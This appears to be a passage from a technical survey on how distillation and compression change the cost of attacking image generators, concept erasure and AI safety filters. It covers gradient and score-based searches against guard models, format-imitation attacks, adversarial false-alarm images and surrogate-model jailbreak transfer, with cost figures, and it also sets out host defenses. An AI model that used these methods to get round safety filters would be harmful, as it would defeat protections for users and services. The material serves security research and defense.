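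Here $G$ is the generator, $p$ the prompt, $R_i$ the scores with their weights $\lambda_i$, and $\eta$ the step size. The term $K$ keeps the noise close in length to ordinary random noise, because a generator can produce junk from noise unlike that used in training. After 50 rounds, the method keeps the best picture it found. On a benchmark of difficult prompts, the method raised the color score of SD-Turbo, a one-step model, from 0.55 to 0.78.

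The search took 20 to 50 seconds per image on an A100. Eyring and colleagues report 10 minutes for DOODL and 40 minutes for D-Flow, two earlier methods used with many-step generators. These times imply a speedup of 12 to 120 times. This range doesn't measure the effect of distillation, because the search methods and generators both differ, and researchers used D-Flow mainly for other tasks.

A more closely matched comparison uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, run for 50 steps, and SD-Turbo, the model distilled from it. The goal of both searches was to raise the score from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text.

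| | DOODL on SD2.1 | ReNO on SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 24 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Time per image | 20 minutes | 10 seconds |
| GPU memory | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| Rise in CLIP score | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The time per round fell 120-fold. The number of network runs would lead us to expect a similar drop, since a 50-step model with ordinary guidance runs its network 100 times per image. But the two methods also compute and apply their gradients differently, and SD-Turbo started from a higher CLIP score (0.36 against 0.26), so this comparison isn't fully controlled either.

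ReNO also got more out of the same number of rounds. On a separate test of whether objects had the right color, shape and texture, its pictures improved by 10 to 18 points, while DOODL's improved by 5 points at most and got slightly worse on shape. The likely reason is that a gradient through a long chain is unstable. It is a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_N} = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_N,$$

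where $x_N$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished picture, and each $J_i$ describes how one step responds to a change in its input. If every step stretches the gradient by 10 percent, 50 steps make it 117 times larger. If every step shrinks it by 10 percent, about half a percent is left. A one-step model has a single factor, so the gradient can neither explode nor vanish in this way.

Once the generator is this fast, other parts of the search take up much of the time, as Amdahl's law predicts. A round on SD-Turbo takes 0.2 seconds with one scoring network and 0.4 seconds with all four. FLUX Schnell, a few-step model with 14 times as many parameters, takes only 0.6 seconds. Memory use differs more, at 15 gigabytes for SD-Turbo and 50 for FLUX Schnell.

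Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) later found in *CARINOX* that some searches on one-step models never fixed an obvious mistake, such as a missing object, because they started from unlucky noise. They therefore ran 50 rounds from each of five starting points and kept the best result. People rated how well the pictures matched their prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. SD-Turbo scored 0.46 by itself, 0.62 with ReNO, 0.67 with a better choice of scoring networks, and 0.75 with the five starts as well. More rounds or more starts added little. On an automated benchmark, the five starts used five times the computation but raised the average only from 0.55 to 0.57.

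All of these searches target images that the generator can produce and has not been trained to avoid. If a developer has erased a concept, there may be no typical noise input that brings it back, and very atypical noise may produce only a damaged image. The experiments show that gradients through a one-step model are usable and take little compute, but an attack could still fail because no noise input produces the target image.

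### Gradient shortcuts on many-step models

An attacker may not need a distilled model to get cheap gradients. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, found a way to skip most of the backward calculation on an ordinary generator. The finished picture is the starting noise after $N$ small corrections:

$$x_0 = x_N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u\!\left(x_i, \tfrac{i}{N}\right),$$

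where $u$ is the network's output at each step. Their shortcut treats every correction as a constant except the one made directly to the starting noise. The gradient then passes from the finished picture to the noise through one step of the network. The generator still has to run all its steps forward to make the picture.

One gradient with the shortcut took 1.6 to 1.9 seconds on an A100, compared with 17 to 30 seconds for DOODL and an adjoint method, which both differentiate the whole chain. By the earlier pass counts, a full gradient with recomputation for a 50-run model takes as much compute as 200 forward passes, and the shortcut takes as much as 52, about a fourfold reduction. The measured speedup was 9- to 18-fold, so part of it probably comes from overhead in the two slower methods.

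Ignoring all but one of the corrections sounds crude. Dou and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most

$$\frac{\lambda^2\rho}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\rho$ limits how steep the score is and $\lambda$, which must be below 1, measures how strongly the steps depend on one another. With $\lambda=0.1$ the error is about 1 percent of $\rho$. With $\lambda=0.9$ it could be eight times $\rho$, and the guarantee would be worthless. They infer that $\lambda$ is small from the fact that a related method for running the steps in parallel settles down after a few iterations.

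In practice the shortcut worked better than the full gradient. In one test, the researchers slightly changed the starting noise to make an image classifier mislabel the generated picture. The shortcut succeeded on 96 percent of 1,179 pictures, while each full-gradient method succeeded on about 52 percent. More accurate gradients had made attacks on DiffPure stronger, but here the instability of long chains seems to have weakened the full-gradient methods. They might have done better with search settings chosen for each method. The task was also fairly easy, since any wrong label counted as a success.

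These timings help explain the 120-fold gap between DOODL and ReNO. Dou and colleagues measured DOODL at 27 seconds per gradient on a similar generator, close to the 24 seconds in the ReNO comparison. The shortcut cuts this to 1.9 seconds without any distillation, and ReNO's one-step model takes 0.2 seconds. Distillation would then account for roughly a tenfold speedup, and the rest could be achieved by differentiating the many-step model more efficiently. This estimate is rough because it combines two papers with different models and scores.

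*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that cut the chain short by computing gradients through a random step or only the last few. Those methods adjust the generator's weights, so tuning once affects every later picture. Noise has to be tuned again for each picture, which Jena and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for large sets of prompts.

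Someone searching for a prompt might avoid running the chain of denoising steps. Developers train an ordinary generator on one noise level at a time, by adding noise to a picture, running the network once and comparing its prediction with the correct one. A prompt search can use the same loss as its score, so each gradient needs only one run of the network, whether the model is the original or the distilled student. Few-step distillation would then save computation only when the attacker generates a picture to check the result. The loss may even be less useful for this search on a student. Ziv and Sharif point out that few-step training replaces the original target, so the student no longer fits it well.

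The table sets the two cheaper methods beside the earlier counts for the whole chain, in forward passes per gradient.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 168 | 12 | 14-fold |
| Whole chain, with recomputation on Large only | 224 | 12 | 19-fold |
| Shortcut through one step | 60 | 6 | 10-fold |
| Single-step training loss | 3 | 3 | None |

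The shortcut on Large takes 60 passes because it still performs all 56 runs, and the one step it differentiates contains two of them. How much few-step distillation saves therefore depends on the attack, and it saves the most for attacks that differentiate the whole chain.

### Distilled generators as attack tools

One experiment used distillation to speed up an attack, but the target was an image classifier and the generator was only a tool. An earlier method, Diff-PGD, alters a photograph to fool a classifier and passes it through a diffusion model in every round, so that the alterations look natural and survive purification. In *MMAD-Purify*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) replaced the diffusion model with a distilled version that needs at most four steps. This cut the attack time from 6.3 to 2.0 seconds on an RTX 3060, a graphics card for home computers.

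The faster attack was also less accurate, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to four large steps reconstructing the photograph less faithfully than many small ones. They corrected this by refining the model's noise prediction about ten times at each step. The published timing doesn't include this refinement, which may cancel much or all of the time saved.

When the attacker had full access to the classifier, a ResNet-50, the repaired attack did worse than Diff-PGD against one purification defense and better against another. Against the defense used in the Diff-PGD experiments, it succeeded on 69.5 percent of images, compared with 79.0 percent for Diff-PGD. Against the defense Liu and colleagues set up themselves, it succeeded on 95.5 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for Diff-PGD.

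### Students and teachers without an attack

Ziv and Sharif's *Haste Makes Waste?*, from October 2026, is the most detailed study of safety in few-step generators. It mainly measures how often they produce unsafe pictures when someone simply requests them. The main test used 1,000 prompts for sexual content and two automatic detectors, NudeNet and SD-Checker. It compared SD3.5 Large with its student SD3.5 Turbo, and FLUX Dev with its student FLUX SCFM. Ziv and Sharif trained FLUX SCFM themselves because the developer of FLUX Schnell has not disclosed that model's teacher.

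| Share of pictures flagged | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX Dev | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, one picture | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| NudeNet, any of five | 52.4% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 63.9% |
| SD-Checker, one picture | 54.2% | 66.5% | 61.1% | 70.7% |
| SD-Checker, any of five | 81.5% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 90.2% |

Both students were less safe than their teachers by every measure. Ziv and Sharif had filtered unsafe pictures out of the second student's distillation data, so those pictures can't be the cause.

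The results for violence are less consistent. On a separate set of prompts, a detector flagged 62.3 percent of pictures from SD3.5 Large and 56.4 percent from its student, SD3.5 Turbo. For FLUX, the rate rose from 54.6 percent for the teacher to 59.7 percent for the student. Ziv and Sharif report these numbers in separate tables and don't compare them. Distillation evidently doesn't make every model more likely to produce every kind of harmful picture.

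Running a model for fewer steps also made it slightly less safe. NudeNet's rate rose from 24.3 to 24.9 percent when SD3.5 Large took 16 steps instead of 28, which could easily be chance, and from 25.6 to 28.1 percent when FLUX Dev took 16 steps instead of 50. Both changes are smaller than the gaps between teachers and students. But the test stopped at 16 steps, where the teachers still produced coherent pictures, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of taking only four steps.

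The study reports no attack costs, but its rates allow a simple estimate for someone who just keeps generating pictures. By NudeNet's rates, one flagged picture takes an average of about 230 network runs from SD3.5 Large (56 divided by 0.243) and about 12 from SD3.5 Turbo (4 divided by 0.323). The student needs 19 times fewer runs because it uses 14 times fewer per picture and produces flagged pictures 1.3 times as often. At the H100 speed and price used earlier, the cost per flagged picture falls from about 3 cents to 0.15 cents. As with repeated replies from language models, some prompts take far fewer runs than the average and others far more.

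A few-step model's pictures also vary less from one random start to the next. Eyring and colleagues compared pictures made from the same prompt and found an average similarity of 0.77 for SD-Turbo and 0.62 for its 50-step teacher. If a few-step model handles a prompt safely at first, trying it again may therefore help an attacker less than it would on the teacher.

### Concept erasure on few-step models

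Ziv and Sharif then applied three existing erasure methods to both kinds of model. ESD trains the model to steer away from a concept. To find the direction to avoid, it compares the network's output with and without the concept in the prompt:

$$\delta = v(z,c) - v(z,\varnothing),$$

where $z$ is a half-finished picture, $c$ the concept and $\varnothing$ an empty prompt. EraseAnything trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and also reduces the attention the model pays to the concept's name. UCE changes how the model interprets particular words, by a direct calculation instead of training. The table shows NudeNet's rates for one picture per prompt. Its last row is for DICE, a new method that Ziv and Sharif designed for few-step models.

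| Erasure method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX Dev | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |
| DICE | Not tested | 3.2% | Not tested | 5.3% |

The older methods always left the student less safe than the teacher, partly because the student was less safe to begin with. EraseAnything removed only 7 percent of the flagged pictures on SD3.5 Turbo, compared with 39 percent on the teacher. UCE removed a slightly larger share on the student (30 percent) than on the teacher (24 percent). Erasing the concept from the teacher before distilling it, which Ziv and Sharif tried only with FLUX, didn't make the student as safe as the erased teacher either. Training the adapter on the teacher and moving it to the student came closest.

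One possible explanation is that aggressive distillation makes a model fragile. Ziv and Sharif changed the network's input or weights by a small random amount and measured how far its output moved. They report the distilled model's sensitivity as a multiple of the many-step model's.

| Models compared | Sensitivity to input | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev | 4.8 | 4.4 |
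| SD3.5 Turbo and SD3.5 Large | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| FLUX SCFM and FLUX Dev | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A model's sensitivity to small weight changes could easily make erasure go wrong, since erasure is itself such a change, but it can't be the whole explanation. Erasure was harder on FLUX SCFM than on its teacher, although FLUX SCFM is hardly more sensitive.

Ziv and Sharif also found that distillation distorts the direction $\delta$. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions in SD3.5 Turbo and its teacher had a similarity of 0.30, and those in FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev only 0.07. They attribute this to guidance, which few-step training builds into the weights, because turning up the guidance on FLUX Dev lengthened $\delta$ in much the same way. However, EraseAnything worked worse with guidance turned off on the two FLUX models that allow it, leaving 26.3 percent of FLUX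 SCFM's pictures flagged instead of 16.3. It should have worked better if guidance were the main problem. Ziv and Sharif describe their analysis as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

The sensitivity ratios come from random input changes rather than an adversarial search, so their implications for an attacker are unclear. If a model reacts strongly to small changes in its input, an attack might need fewer search steps, since each step moves the picture further. Alternatively, the gradients might become less reliable and make the search erratic.

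### The DICE repair

DICE starts from ESD's loss and EraseAnything's attention loss but changes the training in two ways. ESD normally trains on partly denoised images generated by the model itself. In a few-step model, most of these are nearly pure noise, and at those noise levels the model is most fragile and $\delta$ is most distorted. DICE instead mixes the student's finished images with varying amounts of random noise, so that training covers all noise levels equally. It also penalizes the edited model for departing from the original student's output, whereas other methods pull it toward a training target that few-step models no longer follow.

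The repair takes 100 training steps and about five minutes on one H100, or 23 cents at the rental price used earlier. It cut NudeNet's detection rate on SD3.5 Turbo from 32.3 to 3.2 percent, lower than any older method achieved on the teacher, with little loss of picture quality. On FLUX Schnell the rate fell from 23.5 to 4.6 percent. Erasure can therefore work on few-step models, and developers may have been using methods made for slower ones.

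The repair looks less effective by the second detector, SD-Checker, which still flagged 43.1 percent of pictures from the repaired SD3.5 Turbo and at least one of five pictures for 75.3 percent of prompts. The student's speed also still helps the attacker. By NudeNet's rate, the repaired student needs about 123 network runs per flagged picture, ten times as many as before the repair but only about half as many as SD3.5 Large needs with no erasure.

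### Prompt attacks on students

Ziv and Sharif also tested the few-step models against two attacks that search for prompts. Ring-A-Bell uses only the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, and its prompts are meant to work on many generators. UnlearnDiffAtk is a white-box attack that optimizes a suffix for each prompt. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a picture NudeNet flagged.

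| Attack and model | No erasure | ESD | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, SD3.5 Turbo | 72.6% | 19.5% | 12.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell, FLUX Schnell | 84.7% | 70.4% | 31.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell, FLUX SCFM | 83.8% | 41.5% | 22.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, SD3.5 Turbo | 94.1% | 70.6% | 26.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, FLUX Schnell | 87.9% | 75.8% | 45.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, FLUX SCFM | 90.9% | 54.5% | 50.0% |

DICE had the lowest rate in every row, but the white-box attack still succeeded on a quarter to a half of prompts. The UnlearnDiffAtk rates all match whole numbers of prompts out of 34, 33 and 44 for the three models, so each test probably used only a few dozen prompts. If so, the rates are imprecise. The 26.5 percent for SD3.5 Turbo would be 9 successes in 34, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 15 to 43 percent, and the difference between ESD and DICE on FLUX SCFM would be two prompts.

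The experiment doesn't show whether students are easier to attack than their teachers, because it didn't include attacks on the teachers. The number of search steps, running time and computation aren't reported for either attack, so it's unclear how much time or computation the 94.1 percent result on SD3.5 Turbo required. There is also no result for the same prompts without the attack, which would show how much the search contributed. Few-step distillation should hardly change the computation needed for Ring-A-Bell's search, because the search uses the text encoder, which is separate from the part that distillation speeds up.

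A third attack, ReFlux, retrains an adapter to bring back an erased concept. Ziv and Sharif report that it didn't meaningfully raise the rate of unsafe pictures, but they give no numbers. They suspect it failed for the same reason as the older erasure methods, because it trains on a similar loss in the opposite direction. If so, the changes that make a student hard to repair also protect it from this kind of retraining. The protection may not last, since DICE successfully retrains the same students in five minutes and an attacker might be able to adapt ReFlux in a similar way.

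## Attacks on attached safety filters

In Ziv and Sharif's tests of prompt attacks, an attack counted as successful when the detector NudeNet flagged the picture it produced. A company that used NudeNet as a safety filter would have blocked all of those pictures. To get a harmful picture out of such a service, an attacker needs an input that produces the picture and keeps the filter's score below the blocking threshold. How much extra work this adds to the search depends mostly on where the filter runs.

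### Two conditions at once

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, describe a filtered system as a wrapper around a model $G$. The user who sends a prompt $x$ receives the output $G(x)$ only if

$$f_{\text{in}}(x) < \tau_{\text{in}} \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{out}}(G(x)) < \tau_{\text{out}},$$

where $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the scores from a filter on prompts and a filter on outputs, and each $\tau$ is a threshold. Otherwise the user gets an empty reply.

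A gradient-based search can include these conditions as penalties in its loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{harm}}(x) + \lambda_1\max\big(0,\,f_{\text{in}}(x)-\tau_{\text{in}}\big) + \lambda_2\max\big(0,\,f_{\text{out}}(G(x))-\tau_{\text{out}}\big).$$

The first term falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Each penalty becomes zero once its score is below the threshold, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly each filter influences the search.

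A filter also lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If only half of the inputs that would have worked get past it, an attacker needs on average twice as much computation per success, even if the filter itself takes almost none. Getting past the filter can also conflict with getting a useful answer, because a disguised request is harder for the model to answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 hard science questions in two such disguises. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other.

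### Filters on prompts

A prompt filter checks the prompt before the generator runs. An attacker can therefore use the filter alone to search for prompts that pass it, and the compute needed for each gradient doesn't depend on the generator's size.

Many text filters are guard models, language models trained to judge whether text breaks a set of rules. Checking a 100-token prompt takes one forward pass, and a 500-step GCG search against the filter takes as much computation as 65,500 checks under the earlier formulas. That ratio is the same for every filter size, so making a filter cheaper to run also makes the search cheaper by the same factor. The table uses the earlier H100 speed and price.

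| Filter | Parameters used per token | Cost of a million checks | Cost of one 500-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.6 billion | $0.23 | 1.5 cents |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | $0.38 | 2.5 cents |
| Shieldstral 3B | 3 billion | $1.14 | 7.5 cents |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 3.6 billion of 21 billion | $1.37 | 9 cents |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | $3.04 | 20 cents |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its weights. Counting all 21 billion parameters would therefore overstate the compute needed for a search almost sixfold, though the attacker still needs enough memory to hold them all. The table's compute figure for running this filter is too low because it leaves out the reasoning that the model writes before its verdict.

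In experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger classifiers always took more FLOPs to attack, even when they weren't more robust. But all the searches in the table take so little compute that replacing an 8-billion-parameter filter with a small one would hardly change who can run an attack.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a filter that needs little computation to run, though an attacker needs far more to search for inputs that get past it. The filter is a probe, a weighted sum of values that the protected model already computes while it writes a reply. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that the probe adds about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter filter would add 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. But an attacker who wants the probe's gradient has to run the protected model, which takes about 54 billion operations per token, nearly seven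 times as many as the separate filter. This extra computation is less of an obstacle to an attacker who has to run the protected model anyway to find a harmful reply.

Anthropic's system uses the probe to decide which conversations a larger filter should examine, so an input that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches that filter. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of conversations to the larger filter, about 110 times the 0.05 percent that the whole system flagged for refusal. A score just low enough to avoid refusal would therefore not be low enough to avoid the larger filter.

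The combined system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a larger filter on everything. Paid testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. This is the lowest rate among the four systems in the paper, but one discovery is too few to show that the system is stronger than the others. The testers also had no access to weights or gradients.

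### Filters on images

With a filter on finished pictures, the search has to work out how a change in the input $x$ would alter the picture $y = G(x)$, and how that would alter the score:

$$\nabla_x f_{\text{out}}(G(x)) = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}\nabla_y f_{\text{out}}(y).$$

Few-step distillation matters most in this arrangement because computing the first factor requires backpropagating through every pass of the generator. By the earlier estimate, a gradient through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large takes $1.1\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, and one through its four-step student takes $7.7\times10^{14}$. If the filter is a large guard model with 11 billion parameters that reads the picture as 1,000 tokens, it adds $6.6\times10^{13}$ FLOPs to each gradient, which reduces the student's advantage only from 14-fold to 13-fold. A small image classifier would take well under 1 percent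 of the total even with the student, so distilling the filter further would barely reduce the attacker's compute.

Attackers searching only for a prompt that brings back an erased concept can avoid the long chain of denoising steps, because the single-step training loss needs just one run of the network. This shortcut works less well against an image filter, because the filter has to score a picture, and one run from a noisy image gives at best a blurred estimate of the finished picture.

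The calculation applies when a host lets users control what the search adjusts, such as the starting noise. Many services accept a prompt but choose the noise themselves, so an attacker can't supply tuned noise. Someone running the generator privately can tune the noise, but can also delete the filter instead.

### Filters on generated text

A tiny change in the prompt's numerical representation changes a language model's next-token probabilities, but the chosen tokens either stay the same or switch to different ones. The filter reads only the chosen tokens, so its gradient can't pass back through the reply to the prompt.

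The attacker can instead generate replies and run the filter on them. On an 8-billion-parameter model, scoring a 100-token candidate against a fixed target takes $1.6\times10^{12}$ FLOPs. Generating a 256-token reply adds $3.8\times10^{12}$, and a 1-billion-parameter filter needs another $0.7\times10^{12}$ to process the prompt and reply. Each candidate therefore takes nearly four times as much computation as in ordinary GCG. The filter accounts for 12 percent of that computation, so a smaller filter would reduce the total only slightly. Speculative decoding, which hardly speeds up ordinary GCG, becomes useful because every candidate needs a full reply.

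Meta tested how much harder it is to attack a safety filter when it checks a model's replies. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) attacked Meta's own 11-billion-parameter guard with GCG on text and projected gradient descent on images, using 100 harmful conversations for each. The table shows how many the guard wrongly judged safe.

| What the guard judged | What the attack changed | Before attack | After attack |
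|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Text reply | Prompt | 16% | 30% |
| Text reply | Reply | 16% | 75% |
| Prompt with a picture | Picture, by up to 8/255 | 21% | 70% |
| Reply to a prompt with a picture | Picture, by up to 8/255 | 6% | 22% |

The guard was about as easy to fool when it judged replies as when it judged prompts, provided the attack could alter the text being judged. Most of the protection came from the attacker's inability to write the reply directly. The attacker would have to make the language model produce the altered text, without seeing the replies that the guard blocks.

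A filter that reads the reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does, adds another obstacle. The score then has to stay below the threshold at every point $t$ in the reply:

$$\max_t f_{\text{out}}(x, y_{1:t}) < \tau_{\text{out}}.$$

Text that would lower the score comes too late if it follows the harmful part. However, McKenzie and colleagues point out that the user may see the beginning of a harmful reply before the filter stops it, and could piece together fragments from several attempts.

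Researchers disagree about whether a reply filter should also receive the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues withheld it in their system so that text written to get past the prompt filter couldn't also get past the reply filter. Cunningham and colleagues gave their filter both the prompt and the reply, because a coded reply can look harmless without the request that explains the code. Their testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system with separate filters. The best choice may depend on the attacker. The people in Anthropic's tests mostly disguised their requests, and context helps a filter recognize these, while Meta's results show that a gradient search can exploit a prompt that the filter receives.

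### What guard models withstand

Many guard models receive their rules and the text to be judged as one stream, so text that imitates the guard's input format can make the guard judge the wrong passage. Kanwat (2026) studied this weakness in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. The attack got 75.0 percent of inputs past Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from Mistral, on harmful requests that the guard had caught without an attack. Shieldstral catches only about 47 percent of harmful requests without an attack, so the attack reduces its catch rate to roughly 12 percent.

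Kanwat then retrained the guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. If $s(c)$ is the original guard's score for a text $c$ with passages $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the new guard learns to output

$$\max\{s(c),\,s(p_1),\,\dots,\,s(p_n)\}.$$

Training took about 17 minutes on a home graphics card. The share of attacked inputs that got past the filter fell to between 0.8 and 1.6 percent for kinds of imitation not included in the training. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed, although the test was too small to rule out a modest loss. The same training also worked on Llama Guard 3 1B, but that filter then flagged 22.5 percent of harmless texts containing a harmless imitation, up from 2.4 percent.

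The repaired guard held up poorly against attacks designed for it, and attackers hardly needed its gradient to get past it. A search that used only the guard's score, with at most 300 calls per request, got 47 of 50 requests through, usually by arranging the added text in a way that the training had rarely covered. GCG, which does use the gradient, got through on all 20 requests Kanwat tried. With so few requests, the true success rate could be as low as 84 percent, but that would still be a failed defense. For inputs of 200 tokens, 300 calls take about one second on an H100 and cost less than a tenth of a cent, while the full GCG search would cost about 2 cents.

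Surrounding the text to be judged with special markers that users can't type reduced the score search's successes from 47 to 34. Kanwat did not run GCG on that version. Ordinary harmless text chosen by the same search also worked on 26 of the 47 requests, so much of the remaining weakness does not depend on imitating the format.

Better attack algorithms can lower the cost further even when the filter stays the same. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that improved existing search methods and raised the success rate of white-box attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard from at most 50 percent to as much as 80 percent, with a compute budget of about 60 cents per attack.

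Guard models also miss many requests written without any search for inputs that fool them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 fixed prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard 8B, classified 85.3 percent of them correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0 percent on prompts from public collections but only 33.8 percent on the 145 new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had influenced the model's training.

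The drop is less meaningful for some of the other guards, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and at most 10 of the new ones were. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent, but it passed nearly all prompts. The published rates imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups.

Smaller guards did better than larger ones in two families, which Young takes as a sign that size may not help. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9 percent and the 8-billion version 48.4. But the smaller one also wrongly blocked 36 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 3 percent for the larger, so it was mainly stricter. Google's ShieldGemma is a better example because its two versions had similar rates of false alarms. The 2-billion-parameter version caught 44.9 percent of harmful prompts and the 9-billion version 32.2. A smaller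 filter is evidently not always worse, at least against prompts that nobody has optimized.

### Making a filter block harmless images

An attacker may want a filter to block harmless requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary photographs so that guard models would classify them as unsafe. In their scenario, the attacker posts the photographs online, other people upload them to a service, and its filter rejects their requests. The search only has to raise the guard model's unsafe score and doesn't require harmful output, so it doesn't involve the generator.

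The attack worked on 75.6 to 85.9 percent of requests across four guards when it changed each color value by up to 16/255, even though the attacker didn't know what text users would send with the photograph. In a test with smaller changes, JPEG compression lowered the success rate only from 78.4 to 71.2 percent, and smoothing lowered it to 61.4 percent. Each search ran for 2,000 rounds, which costs about 25 cents per photograph for an 11-billion-parameter guard that reads a photograph as 1,000 tokens. One photograph can trigger false alarms for many people.

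The altered photographs rarely worked on a different guard. Only 0.7 to 3.7 percent transferred, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the guards' different image encoders. They didn't design the attack to transfer, since a company attacking a competitor wouldn't want to affect its own filter. An attacker who searched on several guards at once might achieve higher transfer rates.

### What hosts can do about it

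If a filter's weights are private, an attacker can't compute its gradients, however little compute each search step takes. Compression then helps only if the attacker first copies the filter or finds a similar public model. McKenzie and colleagues advise hosts not to release models closely related to the filter or offer them as public moderation services, and to train the filter on private data or from an unreleased model. Kanwat's score-based search suggests that hosts should also hide the filter's scores.

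The wording or delay of a refusal can show an attacker which layer of filtering blocked the request. McKenzie and colleagues attacked a system that filtered both prompts and replies, and defeated it one layer at a time using 507 H100-hours, or about $1,400 at the price used earlier. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every stage even after one has flagged the prompt, so that attackers can't tell which layer refused.

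A safety filter that runs on users' own devices is hard to keep private, because anyone who has the device can extract the filter's weights, even if the developer never published them. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), for example, describes a filter that Meta pruned and quantized to fit on a phone. Compression affects the attack here mainly by making the filter small enough to distribute to users.

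The low transfer rates for altered photographs suggest that using different filters for different products can limit how far one successful attack spreads. How much this hinders a determined attacker depends on the money and labor needed to search for an attack on each filter. If the weights are public and a search costs 2 cents, attacking ten filters costs only 20 cents, but ten filters are a serious obstacle if each search takes weeks of human effort.

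The value of retraining a filter on past attacks also depends on how much it costs the attacker to search again after each update. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that its developers update with failures found in real traffic, with little human checking. *DARWIN* (2026) trains Qwen3Guard against an automated attacker that disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat every odd format as dangerous. Both methods can fix known weaknesses quickly. But Howe and colleagues found that classifiers of every size, after training against attack strings at the end of a prompt, remained vulnerable to strings at the start. Kanwat's repaired guard had a similar weakness. If each new search costs a few cents, frequent retraining mainly stops people who reuse old attacks.

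Account limits are the defense that depends least on computing costs. If a host suspends an account after 20 blocked prompts, a search that needs 300 tries could use up as many as 15 accounts, whether the filter has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. These limits do little against an attacker who runs the search elsewhere and submits only the finished prompt.

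## Searching on a cheap model to attack an expensive one

An attacker who can't compute gradients on a hosted target model can search on a surrogate model and then try the finished prompts on the target. A compressed model may make a good surrogate because each search step takes less computation, and a student distilled from the target may share some of its weaknesses. A developer who publishes a student but keeps its teacher closed gives attackers a surrogate for the teacher. How much this helps them depends on the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks found on the surrogate that also work on the target.

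### Why attacks should transfer

Let $L_S(x)$ be the attack's loss for a prompt $x$ on the student and $L_T(x)$ its loss on the teacher. Then

$$L_T(x) = L_S(x) + \Delta(x),$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the difference between the two models. A search on the student lowers $L_S$, and the attack transfers if $\Delta$ is small for the prompt it finds. If the student matched the teacher's output on every possible prompt, $\Delta$ would always be zero and every attack would transfer. But a student learns from the teacher's replies to ordinary prompts, which look nothing like GCG suffixes.

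These attacks transfer only if the student and teacher behave alike on inputs far from the distillation data. That is more likely if the student has also learned the teacher's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a prompt. A model can refuse harmful requests only if its representations separate them from harmless ones. If both models separate them in much the same way, a suffix that moves a request across the boundary in one model will probably do so in the other.

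*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that two networks can compute the same outputs using different internal representations. An attack on the input works on both networks, but an attack that alters one network's internal values may fail on the other. The same failure occurred in the paper's experiments on image classifiers and language models. This gives a host little protection, because its users can only change the input.

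Attacks should transfer best between models that share weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies fine-tuned versions of public models, which start from the original model's weights. A predictor using the original Llama 2 7B's representations was about 75 percent accurate at determining whether a prompt that defeats safety training would also work on a fine-tuned version not used to build the predictor. A smaller student can't start from all of its teacher's weights. Even shared weights don't guarantee transfer, since attacks found on full-precision Vicuna lost a quarter to a half of their success on its quantized copies.

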